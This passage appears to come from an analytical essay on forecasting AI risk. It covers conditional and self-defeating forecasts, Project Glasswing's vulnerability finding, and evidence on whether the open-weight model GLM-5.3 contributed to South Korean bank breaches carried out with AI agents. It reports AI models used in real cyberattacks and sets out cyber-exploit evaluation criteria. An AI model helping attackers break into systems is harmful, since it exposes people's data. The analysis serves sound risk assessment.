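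That score is excellent, but the question is easier than Ana's and Ben's because a closed model that anyone could pay to use would also count. The criteria rely on wide recognition by "relevant experts". They also leave unclear whether a public model counts if its safeguards block the dangerous requests.

In June, Z.ai's founder predicted that open-weight "Fable capabilities" would arrive "sooner than Q1 2027", according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. The prediction has probably come true on one overall index. Raschka calculates that no public closed model reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score until about the start of September, which implies that Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5, released in June. But if "Fable capabilities" includes Fable's cyber skills, the overall index isn't enough to determine whether the prediction came true.

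Other bets will take longer to check. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert expects Chinese open-weight laboratories to run into funding trouble as soon as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. If the trouble starts in December, the effects might not be visible until September 2027.

### Scoring conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs. Otherwise it is void, like a bet on a cancelled match. The analyst who gave a 40% chance of an attack if Elm published its weights, and 2% if it didn't, can be scored on only one of those forecasts. If Elm publishes and no attack follows, the 40% forecast gets a score of 0.16.

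A conditional forecast can mislead when the people who decide whether its condition is met know something the forecaster doesn't. Suppose 100 foreign laboratories apply to buy advanced chips. With the chips, half would have a 40% chance of building a dangerous model and the other half would have a 10% chance. Officials can use secret evidence to tell the two groups apart. An outside forecaster can't, and gives every laboratory a 25% chance, which is correct on average.

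Officials then approve only the safer half, and five of those 50 laboratories build a dangerous model. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.1125. A rival who predicted 10% for all 100 laboratories scores 0.09 and looks better. But if officials believed the rival and approved every application, they would expect ten dangerous models and get about 25.

Approving some applications at random would remove this bias, but no government will do that with dangerous technology just to get better data. Before it decides, a government can at least ask forecasters for one estimate with the chips and one without, and give them the same evidence that officials have.

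Advisers can also escape scoring by exaggerating. If an adviser says a sale carries a 90% risk, officials will probably refuse it, and nobody will find out that the true figure was 15%. A forecast that understates the risk is more likely to be tested, because the sale is more likely to go ahead.

Sometimes people can't agree on whether a forecast's condition was met. Anthropic argued that if the United States and its allies act now against both distillation and evasion of chip controls, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". Since then, the United States has restricted chip rentals but eased limits on some chip sales, and has accused Chinese companies of distillation without stopping it. Readers could disagree about whether this counts as acting. Because Anthropic wrote only that locking in a lead "may be possible", the forecast couldn't be proved wrong in either case.

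### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Amodei wanted people to fix their software before Chinese models caught up. If they did, his warning could have prevented the attacks he feared, and anyone who later counted attacks might conclude he had exaggerated.

Defenders responded to Mythos. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software, and Fasano and colleagues report that these partners found more than 10,000. Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Some of this increase came from extra spending on the search rather than from a better model. Schneier on Security reports that Microsoft later repaired a record 570 vulnerabilities in one month and about 620 in the next, and it regards the record number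 of repairs as a case of AI helping defenders more than attackers.

A forecaster who expects people to react must decide which probability to announce. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a major attack if hospitals don't prepare and a 10% chance if they do. If the forecaster announces a probability $a$ (up to 50%), the chance that they prepare is $2a$. The true chance of an attack is then

$$0.4 - 0.3 \times 2a = 0.4 - 0.6a$$

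If the forecaster announces 40%, the chance of an attack falls to 16%, so the warning looks exaggerated. If the forecaster announces 16%, fewer hospitals prepare and the chance is about 30%. Only a forecast of 25% would be accurate. But announcing 40% leads to fewer attacks, so a forecaster who cares about hospitals may prefer it despite its inaccuracy. Publishing the two conditional forecasts, 40% without preparation and 10% with it, avoids most of this conflict.

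The claim that Project Glasswing prevented attacks can only be tested through its implications, because nobody can observe the world in which Anthropic released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. If the head start prevented many attacks, GLM-5.3 should be able to exploit many of the flaws that partners repaired before its release. Testers could run it on the old versions of the software and count how many of those flaws it can exploit. If it could exploit hardly any, the claim would be much harder to believe. Attackers should also have had more success against programs that no partner had checked. If both predictions held, they would support the claim without proving it, since attackers might have been slow to adopt GLM-5.3 anyway.

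### Has GLM-5.3 done serious harm?

A forecast of capability is less likely than a forecast of harm to prompt a response that makes it false, because repairing software doesn't change what GLM-5.3 can do. The two can also have very different probabilities. If there is a 70% chance that a capable model appears, a 50% chance that criminals then use it against banks and a 30% chance that they then cause serious damage, the chance of serious damage by this route is 10.5%, so a year without damage would not show that the 70% estimate was wrong.

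In October 2026, Lambert argued that little serious harm had followed GLM-5.3, a fair reply to anyone who had predicted immediate disaster. He had noted in April that similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 "came and went". But GLM-5.3 had been available for only several weeks. If criminals used it for one serious attack a year on average, the chance of seeing none in the first six weeks would be 89%. At one a month the chance would be 25%, and at one a week it would be below 1%. Six weeks without a serious attack would therefore be good evidence against frequent attacks but weak evidence against a few a year. Victims may also take months to discover a break-in, and longer to learn which model the attacker used.

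The South Korean bank breaches are the main evidence on the other side. They came to light on September 30, about a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that they exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, reports about 25,000 affected customers at Shinhan Bank, 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. The data Shinhan lost included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

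The security company CrowdStrike attributed the attacks to an unidentified hacker, probably a Chinese speaker, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The hacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that searches networks for weaknesses and plans attacks by itself. CrowdStrike linked DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 to the operation. The hacker used these models partly through Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

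If CrowdStrike is right, somebody used GLM-5.3 in a successful criminal operation within weeks of its release. The breaches also show that AI agents can get into real banks, which have staff defending them, unlike the simulated networks in the official tests. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack easily. The breaches are weaker evidence for his claim, because nobody had identified the hacker or established how skilled they were.

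They also don't show how much GLM-5.3 contributed. The hacker had two other models and might have done just as well without it. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee call the breaches "an early warning", which is reasonable if it refers to AI-assisted attacks in general. To attribute the breaches to GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits, investigators would need logs showing that it wrote exploits the other models could not.

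Lambert and the committees may not disagree, because the answer depends on what "serious" means. The breaches qualify if it means exposing the personal data of 50,000 people, but the reported theft of customer data does not if it means shutting down a bank for a day. A forecast made in August that "attackers will use GLM-5.3 in a break-in that exposes at least 50,000 people's data by the end of the year" would probably have been right. A forecast that "GLM-5.3 will enable an attack that no earlier model could have" would still be unsettled.

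### Rewriting an official claim

In their November report, the House committees rejected the assumption that Chinese models "remain safely six months behind" American ones in fields such as cybersecurity. They didn't define "safely" or give a measure of the lag, and the sentence combines a claim about competition with one about danger. The table restates the claim as three forecasts, with invented probabilities.

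| | Lag | Capacity | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | The best Chinese open-weight model is less than six months behind the best American model in cyber capability | A Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model that achieves arbitrary code execution on at least 20 of 41 new browser flaws | Attackers use a Chinese open-weight model in a break-in that stops an American bank, hospital or utility from serving customers for 24 hours |
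| Date | On June 30, 2027 | By June 30, 2027 | By December 31, 2027 |
| Probability | 45% | 60% | 15% |
| Elicitation standard | Same tools and budget for both models, safeguards off | Three attempts per flaw, using whichever of two approved set-ups works better | Not needed, since attackers do their own elicitation |
| Resolution criterion | Time since an American model, public or restricted, first reached the Chinese model's score | Flaws must have become public after the model's training ended; results count if they appear by September 30 | Logs must show that the model chose or wrote commands used in the break-in; counts as "no" if unproven by June 30, 2028 |
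| Judge | Epoch AI | CAISI, or UK AISI if CAISI publishes nothing | Two of three investigators named in advance |

The capacity forecast uses new flaws because GLM-5.3 may have memorised old ones. It would still miss a model that a Chinese developer built and kept secret. The harm forecast could turn out wrong because banks and hospitals followed the committees' advice and strengthened their defences.

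The lag could also grow while the danger increases. If an American company announces a much better model next spring, the best Chinese model could fall eight months behind even as it passes the test on new browser flaws. The committees' claim about the lag would then look wrong, even though American banks would have more to fear from Chinese models than they do today.
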